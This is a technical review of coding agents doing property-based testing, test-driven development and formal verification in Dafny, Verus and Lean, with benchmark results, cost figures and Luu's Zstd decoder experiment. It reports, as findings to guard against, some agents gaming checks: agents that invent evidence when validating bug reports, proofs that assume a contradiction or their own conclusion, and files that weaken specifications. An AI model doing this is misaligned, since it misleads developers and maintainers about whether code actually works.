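The comparison is unfair to Agentic-PBT on the first three programs because its tests concentrated on 30 features of each while the fuzzers could exercise the whole program. On PyTorch, all the tools tested the same 50 functions. Each tool ran only once.

The compiler fuzzer MetaMut found 23 compiler crashes, and GrayC, another compiler fuzzer, found four. Agentic-PBT also found four, none of which either fuzzer found. On PyTorch, FlashFuzz and Agentic-PBT each found one crash, and it was the same one.

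Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, hangs or unhandled errors, and the rest were wrong results, so crashes are a poor measure of what property-based tests can do. For example, ArangoDB's function for replacing text returned null instead of an empty string when its input was empty. The agent's test caught this by comparing the result with that of Python's text replacement. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss this bug. SQLancer can catch some wrong results, but it checks one fixed relation between queries, not whether each function behaves as documented.

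Fuzzers generate inputs that reach more of the program, while agents can read the documentation and work out what the output should be. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two by having a fuzzer check properties that a model has extracted from the documentation, but they haven't tried it.

### Starting from the specification

An agent that takes its properties from the code may accept a mistake as the intended behaviour. In November 2026, Shukla and colleagues tested an alternative on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written product requirements. They compared the same two methods as on PBT-Bench, again with Opus 5. They gave the requirements only to the agent that wrote its properties before opening the code.

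| | Specification first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |
| Cost per application | $8.22 | $7.69 |

The methods found 169 distinct candidates in total, including 70 that both found. The difference between 126 and 113 isn't statistically significant, and it reversed in the second and third of three runs, when the code-only agent found more candidates.

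The kinds of bug differed more consistently. In all three runs, input handling accounted for about a quarter of the candidates from the specification-first agent and more than 40% of those from the code-only agent. The code-only agent found, for instance, that a malformed quantity crashed a shopping cart. The specification-first agent found that a user of a photo-sharing application sometimes could not follow a public account. The requirements said that following such an account takes effect immediately, but a request made while the account was private stayed pending.

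A bug in a chat application shows why the source of a property matters even when both agents find the same fault. The server and the interface each implemented the rule for removing a member. When two members had equal rank, the server allowed one to remove the other, but the interface indicated that this wasn't possible. The code-only agent noticed the contradiction and proposed changing the server, even though the server's behavior matched the requirements.

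Requirements alone weren't enough either. In a separate experiment, an agent that took all its properties from the requirements found 78 candidates, while one that took them all from the code found 117. The final method therefore lets the agent add properties after reading the code.

Another instance of Opus 5 decided which candidates were real, and Opus 5 had also built ten of the 25 applications. Two researchers checked 25 candidates by hand and considered all of them real, although they weren't sure that four mattered in practice. A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with as few as 89% of candidates being real, by the calculation used earlier for perfect records.

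### What a confirmed bug leaves unknown

A confirmed bug shows that an agent, at least once, chose a valid property, generated an input that broke it and recognised the wrong result. In these studies, the prompt told the agent to use property-based testing. The bug doesn't show how often the agent would do the same in other software, or whether a person given the same time would have found more bugs.

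The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much they missed. If Shukla and colleagues' two methods had found bugs independently, the estimated total would be

N = (126 × 113) / 70 ≈ 203,

so 169 candidates would be most of them. But the three runs of each method together produced 270 distinct candidates. The reviewing model grouped that larger set afresh, so the counts aren't exactly comparable, but the first estimate was almost certainly too low. Searches by the same model tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes the remaining number look smaller than it is.

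In July 2026, PostgreSQL developers discussed a bug involving EXCLUDE, a little-discussed option for leaving rows out of a calculation (*BUG #19533*). The developer David Rowley wanted to know whether the bug had come from real use or from a tool, because he didn't know how many people used the option. Another participant tried the option by hand and found three more apparent bugs. Confirming that the first bug was real had not shown how much it mattered or what else was wrong nearby.

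Counts of confirmed bugs also leave out most of the human effort. In a later phase, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review serious-looking bugs, which took an average of one hour per bug, and then checked the ones that passed themselves before filing any. At an hour each, reviewing all 984 original reports would take about seven times as long as the 137 hours the agent took to produce them.

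Other bug-finding projects have discarded even more reports. *AnyPoC* (2026), a system that tests whether agents' bug reports are true, reduced over 2,000 reports on programs such as Firefox and SQLite to 121 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 108. It uses a separate check because agents that validate reports are biased towards success and sometimes invent evidence. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

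When nobody filters the reports first, maintainers have to. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the effect on curl, the data-transfer tool he leads. His figures are for security reports, which also require maintainers to judge whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. Several people often run the same tools and report the same problem. If a report takes t hours to assess and a fraction p of reports are real, finding each real bug takes t/p hours. At one hour per report, that is 1.8 hours at a precision of 56% and 3.3 hours at 30%, excluding the time to fix the bug.

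## Does telling an agent to use a technique make its code more correct?

PBT-Bench shows that asking for property-based testing can help an agent find more planted bugs in someone else's library, but not that it makes the agent's own code more correct. Luu tested the effect on agents' own code in September 2026 by having them write the same program under 30 sets of instructions, most of which named a testing or verification technique. None clearly beat giving no testing instructions.

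### The task and the instructions

Each agent had to write a complete decoder for Zstandard (Zstd), a widely used compression format, from the published standard and its list of corrections. Luu had designed the task for an earlier comparison of programming languages. Each agent worked in a container without internet access, so it couldn't look up an existing decoder. Hidden tests then checked the result; the language comparison used 34. The tests covered cases that a careful reader could easily derive from the standard, and Luu removed one that even the official Zstd program failed.

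For the testing experiment, Luu used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol at medium and xhigh effort, and every agent wrote its decoder in Rust. There were 26 prompts. The one he calls Default gave no advice about testing, and the others added a short instruction such as "Use Lean 4" or "Use QuickCheck". Some named a general technique, some named a particular library or formal tool, and a few asked the agent to audit its code. One just told the agent to make no mistakes. In four more conditions, the agent had a skill file about testing. Luu ran each condition about 80 times at each effort level, for a total of roughly 4,800 runs.

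He scored a condition by the share of its runs in which the decoder passed every hidden test. This measure is strict because a decoder that mishandles one unusual case counts the same as one that can't decode anything. If a decoder has an independent 98% chance of passing each of 34 tests, it passes all of them only about half the time (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50).

### Predictions and results

Luu recorded his predictions before he saw the results, along with his confidence in each.

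| Prediction | Confidence | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development (TDD) will do worse than average | 55% | correct |
| Formal methods will not stand out | 52% | correct, but not for the reason he expected |
| "Make no mistakes" will not beat Default | 95% | correct |
| The ECC skill file will not stand out | 65% | correct |
| The skill file for Hegel, a property-based testing library, will not stand out | 65% | correct |
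| The skill file from the security company Trail of Bits will not stand out | 55% | correct |

If the predictions had been independent and his confidence exactly right, all six would have come true only about 6% of the time. But five of them said that some instruction would fail to help, so they were likely to come true together if instructions in general didn't help. Two expectations he hadn't written down were wrong. He thought Lean would do well among the formal tools, but it came near the bottom. He also thought a skill file he had written in about two minutes would do poorly, but it came first.

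Default finished ninth of the 30 conditions. Luu's skill file was followed by two conditions in which agents used proptest, a property-based testing library for Rust, and then by the theorem prover ACL2 and Kani. Verus came last, just below Alloy and differential testing.

Luu himself warns against reading much into this order. By the standard formula for comparing two success rates, the difference between two conditions with 80 runs each has a 95% margin of error of up to

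1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.155,

or about 15 points either way. With 30 conditions, some large gaps are certain to appear by luck. If every condition had a true success rate of 50%, the best and the worst would typically end up about 23 points apart at a single effort level.

Default's good result is weak evidence too. In a random ranking, any given condition has a 30% chance of finishing ninth or better. "Make no mistakes" finished sixth, slightly above Default, and Luu couldn't tell its runs apart from Default runs at any level of detail. If we treat the two as repeats of the same condition, the chance that both would finish in the top nine is about 8%. This weakly suggests that the other instructions did some harm on average.

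Luu told one group of agents to use proptest and another to use property-based testing with any library, and every agent in the second group also chose proptest. The two groups finished next to each other near the top of the ranking. Agents also benefited somewhat from proptest's shrinking of failing inputs. But nobody had predicted that proptest would do well, and two other property-based testing libraries, QuickCheck and Hegel, finished in the bottom third.

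The ranking of the conditions also changed with effort level. Verus had the lowest score at medium but was only slightly below average at xhigh. The condition that asked for an audit after implementation was below average at medium but had the best score at xhigh.

### What the agents did

Luu looked at how the agents had worked and found that most had used the named technique superficially. They wrote the ordinary Rust unit tests they would have written anyway and added a little of what the prompt asked for.

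| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| QuickCheck | All used the library, but 63 checked only one property |
| TDD | 67 had a failing test before writing substantial code, compared with none under Default |
| Fuzzing | 10 generated structured inputs, and about 5 of those found real bugs |
| Differential testing | 135 made some kind of comparison, but none wrote two complete decoders |
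| TLA+ | 159 wrote a model, and 30 modelled the decoding steps that often had bugs |
| Kani | 1 found a non-trivial bug that led to a change in the code |
| Audit | 152 audited their code, and 151 reported a problem and changed something |

The Verus agents applied Verus only to separate arithmetic, never to the decoder's own code. They proved, for example, that a valid position in the data stays within bounds after an operation, but the bugs were rarely in this kind of arithmetic. One proof assumed its own conclusion, that three numbers were above zero and no greater than a limit.

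The TLA+ agents usually built their models after writing most of the code and ordinary tests. Some found and corrected mistakes in their models, but Luu found no case in which this changed the Rust code. One agent using Alloy did change its code after the tool found a counterexample in which a number overflowed 8 bits. The real decoder used 64 bits, so the agent had added complexity to prevent something that couldn't happen.

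The fuzzing agents mostly sent random bytes to the decoder. A normal Zstd frame starts with a fixed four-byte marker, which random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so these inputs test little beyond whether the decoder rejects invalid data. Agents also altered valid files at random, but the decoder mostly rejected those too. The few agents that generated structured inputs succeeded much more often, which suggests that fuzzing could have helped if more agents had done the same.

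TDD changed the agents' behaviour more than most instructions did. They wrote twice as many tests and alternated more often between testing and coding, although only a few worked in the small steps TDD calls for. Yossi Kreinin suggests that writing tests first might lead to worse tests because the writer knows less about which parts of the code will be difficult, and so is less likely to test the places where bugs will be. Luu finds the cause unclear, because Verus agents made some of the same mistakes without writing their tests first.

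When Luu asked agents to audit and fuzz the risky parts of the decoder, most of those working at medium ignored the instruction. Those working at xhigh chose parts where agents often made mistakes, but they fuzzed them with mostly invalid inputs, and many checked only for crashes. Audits also missed errors, because an agent that had misread the standard often misread it again. In 42 of the audit runs, a separate agent did the checking, and those runs scored worse. The agents may have asked for help because they were already struggling, so this doesn't show that independent audits do harm.

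### Three bugs that the tests missed

Many agents did test the feature that they got wrong, but with an input for which the wrong code gives the right answer. Luu's clearest example concerns the order of bits. Zstd stores part of its data in streams that the decoder has to read backwards. In a simplified form, the mistake looks like this:

```python
def read_stream(bits):
    """Return the bits in the order the decoder needs."""
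    return bits    # should be bits[::-1], the reverse order

assert read_stream([1, 0, 0, 1]) == [1, 0, 0, 1]    # passes
assert read_stream([1, 0, 0, 0]) == [0, 0, 0, 1]    # fails
```

The first input is a palindrome, so reversing it makes no difference. Agents often used such inputs in their tests. In one run with Luu's own skill file, the agent identified the bit order as risky, worked out the expected result independently and audited the code. It still failed, because its test input was a palindrome.

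A random input would probably have caught the mistake. Only one in 16 random strings of eight bits is a palindrome, and only one in 256 strings of 16 bits. But the oracle must also be right. If an agent writes an encoder and a decoder that both omit the reversal, a round-trip test will pass on every input because the two mistakes cancel out.

The other example is a formula that combines two bytes into one number. In the standard, it is

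byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00,

where << 8 means "shift left by eight bits", or multiply by 256, and 0x7F00 is 32,512. Many agents replaced the last plus sign with OR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and sets each bit of the result to 1 if either number has a 1 there. OR gives the same result as addition only if the two numbers have no 1s in the same position.

| byte1 | byte2 | With plus (correct) | With OR |
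|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| 1 | 0 | 32,513 | 32,513 |
| 1 | 1 | 32,769 | 32,513 |
| 0 | 128 | 65,280 | 65,280 |

The two versions agree only when byte2 is 0 or 128. A test that picks byte2 at random and compares the result with the standard's formula would therefore expose the bug 254 times out of 256. A tester who tried only the smallest possible values would miss the bug, although boundary values are often good test inputs.

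Some agents made this mistake even though they used SMT solvers to prove facts about the same calculation. A solver could have found an input for which the agent's formula and the standard's formula give different results, but only if the agent had asked it to compare the two.

Agents also had trouble with a table that tells the decoder where each of four compressed streams begins. Of the 160 Verus runs, 89 included a test of this feature, the same number as under Default. But the Verus and TDD agents' tests were more often wrong or too easy than the Default agents' tests. Some tests made all four streams identical, so a decoder that mixed them up would still pass.

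### Skill files

Codex found three of the four skill files when Luu asked it to look for testing advice. All three finished below Default, and agents didn't always open them.

| Skill file | Runs that opened it, out of 160 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hegel | 157 | Cost rose by 26% at medium and 41% at xhigh, with slightly worse results |
| Trail of Bits | 108 | It recommends proptest, but only with approval to add a library |
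| ECC | 153 | Agents wrote more tests, many of them trivial |

The Hegel file and the reference it loads total more than 20,000 tokens, which the agent reread at many later steps. The file also led agents to write more tests, mostly crash checks and round-trip tests of parts of the decoder that were already likely to work. The Trail of Bits agents worked alone and had nobody to ask for approval, so they did not use the library.

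ECC, a popular collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, finished just below Default. Luu thinks this overstates how good its testing file is, because a file shouldn't get credit for runs in which the agent didn't use it. The agent never opened the file in seven runs and opened it late in nine more, and all 16 of those decoders passed every test. Without these runs, ECC falls below average. But removing them makes the comparison with Default less fair, because agents may have skipped the file when the work was going well. For a user who wants to know what happens after installing the file, the result from all 160 runs is more useful.

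Luu's own file had five short instructions, which included thinking of plausible misreadings of the standard, choosing test inputs that would tell them apart, preferably asymmetric ones, and avoiding tests that only look for crashes. As a result, more of the agents' random tests were meaningful, though the tests were still worse than Luu would expect from a person. The agents almost never followed the advice to recheck risky parts in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation. The file ranked first, but that could easily be luck, and Luu considers it a rough draft.

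He suspects that most testing skill files fail because they read like tutorials for people. A model can already explain roughly what property-based testing is, so he thinks a file should correct the model's usual mistakes instead. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) found some support for this idea in a different field, web development. It tested 31 public skill files on 1,000 tasks, using irrelevant text of the same length as a control. Within the files that helped, rules about what to avoid worked better than long examples. The files that helped one model often didn't help another.

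Other research also suggests that skill files change what agents do more than how well they do it. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a comparison on 49 tasks in which adding such files changed agents' behaviour but hardly changed their success rate. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) made 3,920 paired comparisons across four combinations of agent and model. Only a few files helped, by up to 17.7 points, because they supplied steps that the agent would otherwise have left out.

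### Objections to the experiment

Luu used a one-line prompt to find out what simple instructions achieve, and many people do prompt agents this way. The most obvious objection is that nobody should expect much from such a prompt, because someone who wanted good property-based tests would explain which properties matter and look at the first results. The experiment shows little about what a detailed prompt would do.

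Luu's experiment also used mainly one task, a decoder with a precise written standard. In most commercial software, by contrast, much of the difficulty lies in finding out what the program should do. The task also suits some techniques better than others. TLA+ and Spin, for example, are most useful for systems in which several processes interact, which a decoder isn't. Luu ran a smaller test with the standard for IMAP, an email protocol, and TDD again did worse, but he gives no figures. All the agents used the same model and scaffold, and he had already seen several habits change between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

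The experiment is hard to check because Luu wrote it up quickly and left out the full prompts and a description of the setup. Agents had set up the experiment from short instructions, and two striking early results disappeared once he corrected errors in the setup. He had fixed more than 100 such errors in the language comparison, counting each language separately, and expected that more remained. He also weakened the ACL2 result by excluding runs that used up the available 192 GiB of memory.

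The mutation testing condition may not have been a fair trial. Luu doesn't mention giving agents a tool that plants faults automatically, and the agents seem to have altered the code by hand. Agents would find it harder to ignore a build that fails when the tests miss too many planted faults than a phrase in a prompt.

These problems and the sampling error make most of the ranking unreliable. We can't determine from this experiment whether Kani is better than Verus for agents, or whether TDD makes their code worse. The experiment also compared poor uses of each technique, so it isn't evidence that property-based testing or formal verification wouldn't help an agent that did them well.

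The evidence on what the agents did is much stronger. The 10 fuzzing runs with structured inputs are 6% of the 160, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 11%. Even at the top of that range, nearly nine in ten agents would have fuzzed without structured inputs. Some counts depend on Luu's judgement, since he doesn't publish his criteria and says that models were poor at analysing the results for him. But there is little room for disagreement about whether a run contains a second decoder or how many properties it checks. These findings apply to GPT-5.6 Sol with one-line prompts and may not hold for later models.

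### Do other experiments agree?

No full replication seems to exist, but several studies have tested similar instructions. The closest check on TDD is *TDD inside the agent loop*, an August 2026 article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small programs for three business problems, with or without instructions to follow TDD. All runs had to reach 80% code coverage. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions with no information about how Sonnet had produced them.

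| Task | Mutation scores without TDD | Mutation scores with TDD | Tokens used with TDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90%, 92% | 94%, 93% | 8.5 times as many |
| Medium | 84%, 90% | 81%, 77%, 90%, 81% | 3.0 times as many |
| Larger | 89%, 87% | 85%, 86% | 4.9 times as many |

TDD brought no consistent gain in mutation scores, and Opus usually ranked the solutions written without it slightly higher. The token counts overstate the extra cost because they include cached text, which the model rereads cheaply. Six solutions without TDD are far too few to rule out a modest benefit, and another model judged the quality.

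The TDD agents in this experiment wrote fewer tests than the others, while Luu's wrote more, so the number of tests doesn't explain the poor results in both. One possible cause is that the TDD agents let the design grow one test at a time, while the others designed the whole program before they started. Writing tests first didn't prevent wrong oracles either. One TDD solution added a number of employees to a dollar amount, and one of its tests required that wrong total.

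*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports better results from using software to enforce TDD. A program led agents through the steps of building web applications and gave them the test results. With the model MiniMax M3, every version of TDD raised average accuracy on 20 applications, in both a minimal agent and a full-featured one. Another model gained 15.5 to 16.8 points from a starting accuracy of 67.8%. But Qwen3.5 didn't improve consistently when it had to both write the application and interpret the failed tests.

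*TDAD* (2026) also found that giving agents information helped more than giving them a procedure. Instructions to follow test-driven development made smaller models break more of a project's working features. A tool that showed the agent which existing tests a change might affect reduced such damage by 70%. The researchers had not yet tried this with the strongest models.

The contrast is similar for audits. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to treat its finished repair as wrong until it had proved otherwise. In a long prompt, they also listed edge cases to try and warned against copying expected results from the code. The agent could make up to three audits, and between 78% and 85% of them changed nothing. With audits, it solved 184 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and took more than four times as many steps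 as in single attempts without audits, which solved 189. The agents in Luu's audit condition changed something nearly every time, but the instruction didn't clearly help them either.

Mohsin and colleagues got a larger benefit from a check that the agent couldn't skip. As in fail-to-pass scoring, their software ran the agent's test of the reported bug with and without the repair, and gave the repair no credit if the test passed both times. With this check, a search through several possible repairs solved 264 tasks. When the software ran the test only on the repaired code, the same search solved 237, about as many as the 234 solved by making eight attempts. This is good evidence that the check helped, at least for a fairly weak model.

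### What a few more sentences can do

Luu thinks it is easy to get better tests from an agent than his one-line prompts produced. In his experience on other projects, looking at the agent's work and typing a few more sentences often puts it on the right track quickly. Once a reasonable structure for testing exists, agents can add to it without much supervision. Jamie Brandon told Luu about a similar experience, in which he got reasonable end-to-end tests (which run the whole program) only after moving the tests into a separate package and telling the agent to keep them there and not to change the program's public interface.

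These are two people's impressions, and Luu's experiment had no condition with this kind of guidance. His account of fuzzing suggests that the guidance has to be fairly specific. Luu found that agents chose poor ways to vary the inputs, and that when he listed better ones and asked for combinations, they combined them badly. He could write instructions that worked, but only because he knew what to ask for. A user with less testing experience might get much less from instructions of the same length.

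Useful guidance for Zstd might take only a few minutes to write. Someone who had looked at the format could ask for streams that aren't palindromes and for four streams with different contents. But that advice would help with only one decoder, and Luu doubts that a general set of testing steps would suit every project.

### Could training explain it?

Models learn to work as agents partly through reinforcement learning. They attempt tasks in a training environment, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People Luu asked about agents' poor tests told him that models get their abilities from such environments. He suspects that AI companies have built few good ones for testing. Agents have become good at making code run faster, which is easy to score automatically, and he sees no obvious reason why testing should be much harder to score. Perhaps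 too few people who build the environments know effective testing techniques.

Researchers have trained models to write tests, but Luu objects that much of this work teaches small unit tests with fixed inputs and outputs, the habit he wants agents to lose. Kreinin argues that most software has poor tests, so an agent that falls back on the examples it learned from will write poor tests too. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that for all five models they analysed, more than half of the assertions in the tests required one exact value, while at most 23% checked a more general property. But they studied bug repairs, where an exact value is often the natural thing to check, and their data can't show where the habit came from.

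Mohsin and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training can improve testing. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B write both a repair and a test, and rewarded it for each. Leaving out two small terms, the reward was

R = 3C + V,

where C is 1 if the repair is correct and 0 otherwise, and V is a score for the test. To calculate V, the software collected s wrong versions of the repair and counted the number k that made one of the test's assertions fail:

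V = k/s + b + h.

The bonus b is 0.5 if the test catches every wrong version. The penalty h is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong repair by the agent, and −0.25 if it rejects a correct one. A test without assertions that accepts a wrong repair therefore scores −0.5. A test that judges the repair correctly scores 0.75 if it catches six of eight wrong versions and 1.5 if it catches all eight.

After this training, the median number of assertions per test rose from 0 to 11, and the share of wrong repairs that passed the tests fell from 27% to 13%. The model also solved 43.0% of the 270 tasks held out of training, up from 35.2%. Training that rewarded only correct repairs improved the tests about a third as much, so learning to fix bugs doesn't automatically teach a model to test well.

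The reward gave no credit when a wrong version merely crashed the test. In a variant that gave credit for crashes, 33% of the repairs that the tests accepted were correct, compared with 42% under the original reward. Withholding credit for crashes could plausibly train agents not to write the crash-only checks that Luu saw.

The improvement was smaller for unfamiliar mistakes. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of wrong repairs with the kinds of fault used in training, but only 74% of wrong repairs that other systems had produced by accident. They also rejected about a fifth of the correct repairs. The experiment supports Luu's view that suitable training can teach testing. It doesn't support his guess about why GPT-5.6 Sol tests poorly, because OpenAI hasn't published the environments it used. The tests checked reported bugs, so the results also don't show whether the same method would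 teach an agent to choose good properties or generate structured inputs.

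## Can agents prove that code meets a specification they are given?

By late 2026, the strongest agents could prove that most single functions and short programs met a given specification, if they had enough time. The studies below give the agent a specification to satisfy, whereas in Luu's Zstd experiment agents had to choose what to prove and mostly chose simple arithmetic facts. Scores on this task have risen so fast that results from early 2026 already understate what agents can do.

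### A loop that Dafny can verify

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Suppose an agent must write a Dafny program that computes this sum and prove it correct. The task supplies the first three lines, which contain the specification that the result must equal n × n for every n ≥ 0, and the agent writes the rest.

```dafny
method SumOfOdds(n: int) returns (total: int)
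  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant total == i * i
  {
    total := total + 2 * i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny can't run the loop for every possible n. Instead it uses the two invariants and checks three things:

1. The invariants hold before the first pass, when both variables are 0.
2. Every pass preserves them. If total is i² before the pass, it is i² + 2i + 1 afterwards, which is (i + 1)².
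3. They imply the required result when the loop ends. At that point i is at least n, and the first invariant limits it to at most n, so i equals n and total equals n².

Dafny also works out that the loop must end, because n − i shrinks on every pass. It therefore accepts the program.

If the agent leaves out the second invariant, Dafny reports that it can't prove the result, even though the program is correct. If the agent keeps the invariant but adds 2i + 2 instead of 2i + 1, Dafny reports that it can't prove that the loop preserves the invariant. After either message, the agent has to work out whether the program or the proof is at fault.

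### Why Verus and Lean are harder

Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but Verus checks Rust code, whose integers are bounded. An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold n² only up to n = 65,535, so the specification must limit n or use a larger type. The agent must also prove that no step of the loop overflows, by showing that (i + 1)² is at most n² whenever i is less than n. SMT solvers are unreliable with products of variables, so the agent may have to prove this inequality separately.

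In Lean, the program is usually a recursive function, followed by its proof:

```lean
def sumOfOdds : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => sumOfOdds n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem sumOfOdds_eq (n : Nat) : sumOfOdds n = n * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [sumOfOdds, ih]
    ring
```

The theorem line is the specification. The agent has to choose induction, which serves the same purpose as the loop invariant. The case n = 0 is immediate. In the other case, `ih` is the assumption that the theorem holds for k. The `rw` step expands the function's definition and applies that assumption, and `ring` does the remaining algebra. A proof about a realistic program may need hundreds of such steps, and the agent has to know or look up the library theorems it uses.

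Zhao and colleagues traced the errors of Gemini 3 Flash in all three languages. In Dafny, the model soon fixed its syntax errors and spent its remaining attempts on the logic. In Verus, which combines Rust's syntax with its own, many attempts still failed on syntax or types after 15 rounds of correction. In Lean, the model often cited theorems that don't exist.

### Three scores from 2025

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) is the usual starting point for comparison. It tested nine models on several thousand tasks. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the verifier's errors after each failure.

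| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures, 82%, 44% and 27%, come from the last row, so they are higher than any one model achieved.

The success rates also don't measure how much harder one language is than another, because the tasks differ. A language model translated many of the specifications between languages. In a sample of successful solutions that the researchers inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones. One group of 603 Lean tasks used a feature so new that the nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. Without that group, the Lean success rate would be about 33%. On a set of tasks about arithmetic with very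 large numbers, the models did better in Lean (12.9%) than in Verus (4.8%).

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) later retested only 423 of the Lean tasks. It dropped the groups whose specifications came from documentation, from Python code, or partly from files collected from GitHub.

### The same 77 algorithms in each language

AlgoVeri, from February 2026, allows a fairer comparison because experts in formal methods wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages for each of its 77 algorithms. The table shows the share of solutions that the verifier accepted, followed by the share that also passed a language model's check that the program used the requested algorithm.

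| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 55.8% → 40.3% | 26.0% → 24.7% | 9.1% → 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 49.4% → 42.9% | 14.3% → 11.7% | 23.4% → 11.7% |

Dafny was still the easiest for both models, so the differences between the 2025 scores weren't only due to the choice of tasks. But Lean was not always harder than Verus. Gemini did three times as well in Verus as in Lean, while GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in both after the second check.

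Some of the solutions that failed the second check cheated, for example by telling the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. The rest used a simpler algorithm than the task asked for. Bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy a sorting specification, so a proof about the simpler program can still be valid.

Repeated repair nearly tripled Gemini's pass rate in Dafny between the first attempt and the last round. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, gained almost nothing after the first few rounds. For the same amount of computation, starting again worked about as well for it as repairing an old attempt, or better. The verifier's error messages apparently help only a model that is good enough to act on them.

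### Repairing proofs with the verifier's help

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent around this kind of repair. The agent writes a Dafny file, runs the verifier, records what it learned from the failure and tries again, up to 20 times. Simple checks and a second model reject files that weaken the specification or avoid the proof.

They first tested AxDafny on DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs with their invariants and other proof hints removed. In the example above, the agent would receive everything except the two invariant lines. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny completed 725 tasks (92.7%), while the same model completed 68.5% in a single attempt. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds. Language models had already become much better at DafnyBench. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the best single-model score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

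Writing a program and its proof together is harder than restoring hints. To test the harder task, Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny specifications. AxDafny solved 56.4% of them, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% directly, but it had only one attempt per problem, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AxDafny's design from the effect of its extra attempts.

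Many of the verified programs were too slow to pass the competition's own tests. The researchers converted the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on those tests. Of these, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time, six ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on running time, so agents could choose slow algorithms that were easier to verify. The conversion to Python also made the programs slower.

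With human direction, models can help verify much harder algorithms. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes several months of such work, which produced proofs of up to almost 10,000 lines. One proof was for Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up the nodes of a graph and is known to be difficult to verify. The paper does not compare this work with that of people working without a model, so the time saved is unknown.

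### Scores from late 2026

The largest improvement came in Lean, which had the lowest scores in 2025. In November 2026, *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues) gave all 77 AlgoVeri tasks to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training for them. The model wrote a program and a Lean proof for every task, completing 66 on the first attempt and the other 11 after restarting from its saved work. At the model's list prices, the average task would have cost nine cents, including failed attempts.

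This result isn't directly comparable with the 7.8% and 11.7% in the table above, because Ganguly and colleagues counted any program that met the specification, whatever algorithm it used. On that basis, the best Lean score in the original study was 26%, which GPT-OSS-120B reached with ten tries of 15 rounds each. The new agent could also take up to 10,000 steps per run, with no time limit. Even so, the rise from 26% to 100% in nine months shows that the early scores were far below the highest achievable.

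A second example is VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competition problems in Rust. When it came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best score for writing Verus proofs of given programs, at just under 14% with one attempt. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

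In one of these problems, a loop reverses the digits of a number by moving them from a variable `cur` to another variable, `res`. Opus found the invariant that continuing the specification's reversal rule from the current values of `cur` and `res` produces the right final answer. This is harder to think of than total = i², because it describes the work still to be done. The benchmark's Verus proof, which the agent didn't receive, uses essentially the same idea.

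The change from Verus to Lean probably doesn't explain the improvement. When Serbanuta and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 with the benchmark's Verus procedure on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, it failed on only one.

Nine models attempted ten of the theorems at five effort levels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, proved none in 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at low effort and all ten at every higher level. GPT-6 Luna proved none at low or medium effort and eight at xhigh. Most of the other models proved all ten at the lowest level, so more effort only raised the cost. Ten theorems are too few to rank the best models.

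### How much the limits and the programs matter

The same models did much worse on *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, November 2026), a benchmark of 159 Rust programs. Li and Wang translated the programs into Lean, wrote a specification for each, and limited most agents to 100 tool calls, such as reading a file or running Lean.

| Model | Result in the studies above | AutoSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | all 1,325 VeriContest theorems | 73.0% |
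| GPT-6 Sol | all 10 sampled theorems at medium effort | 18.9% |
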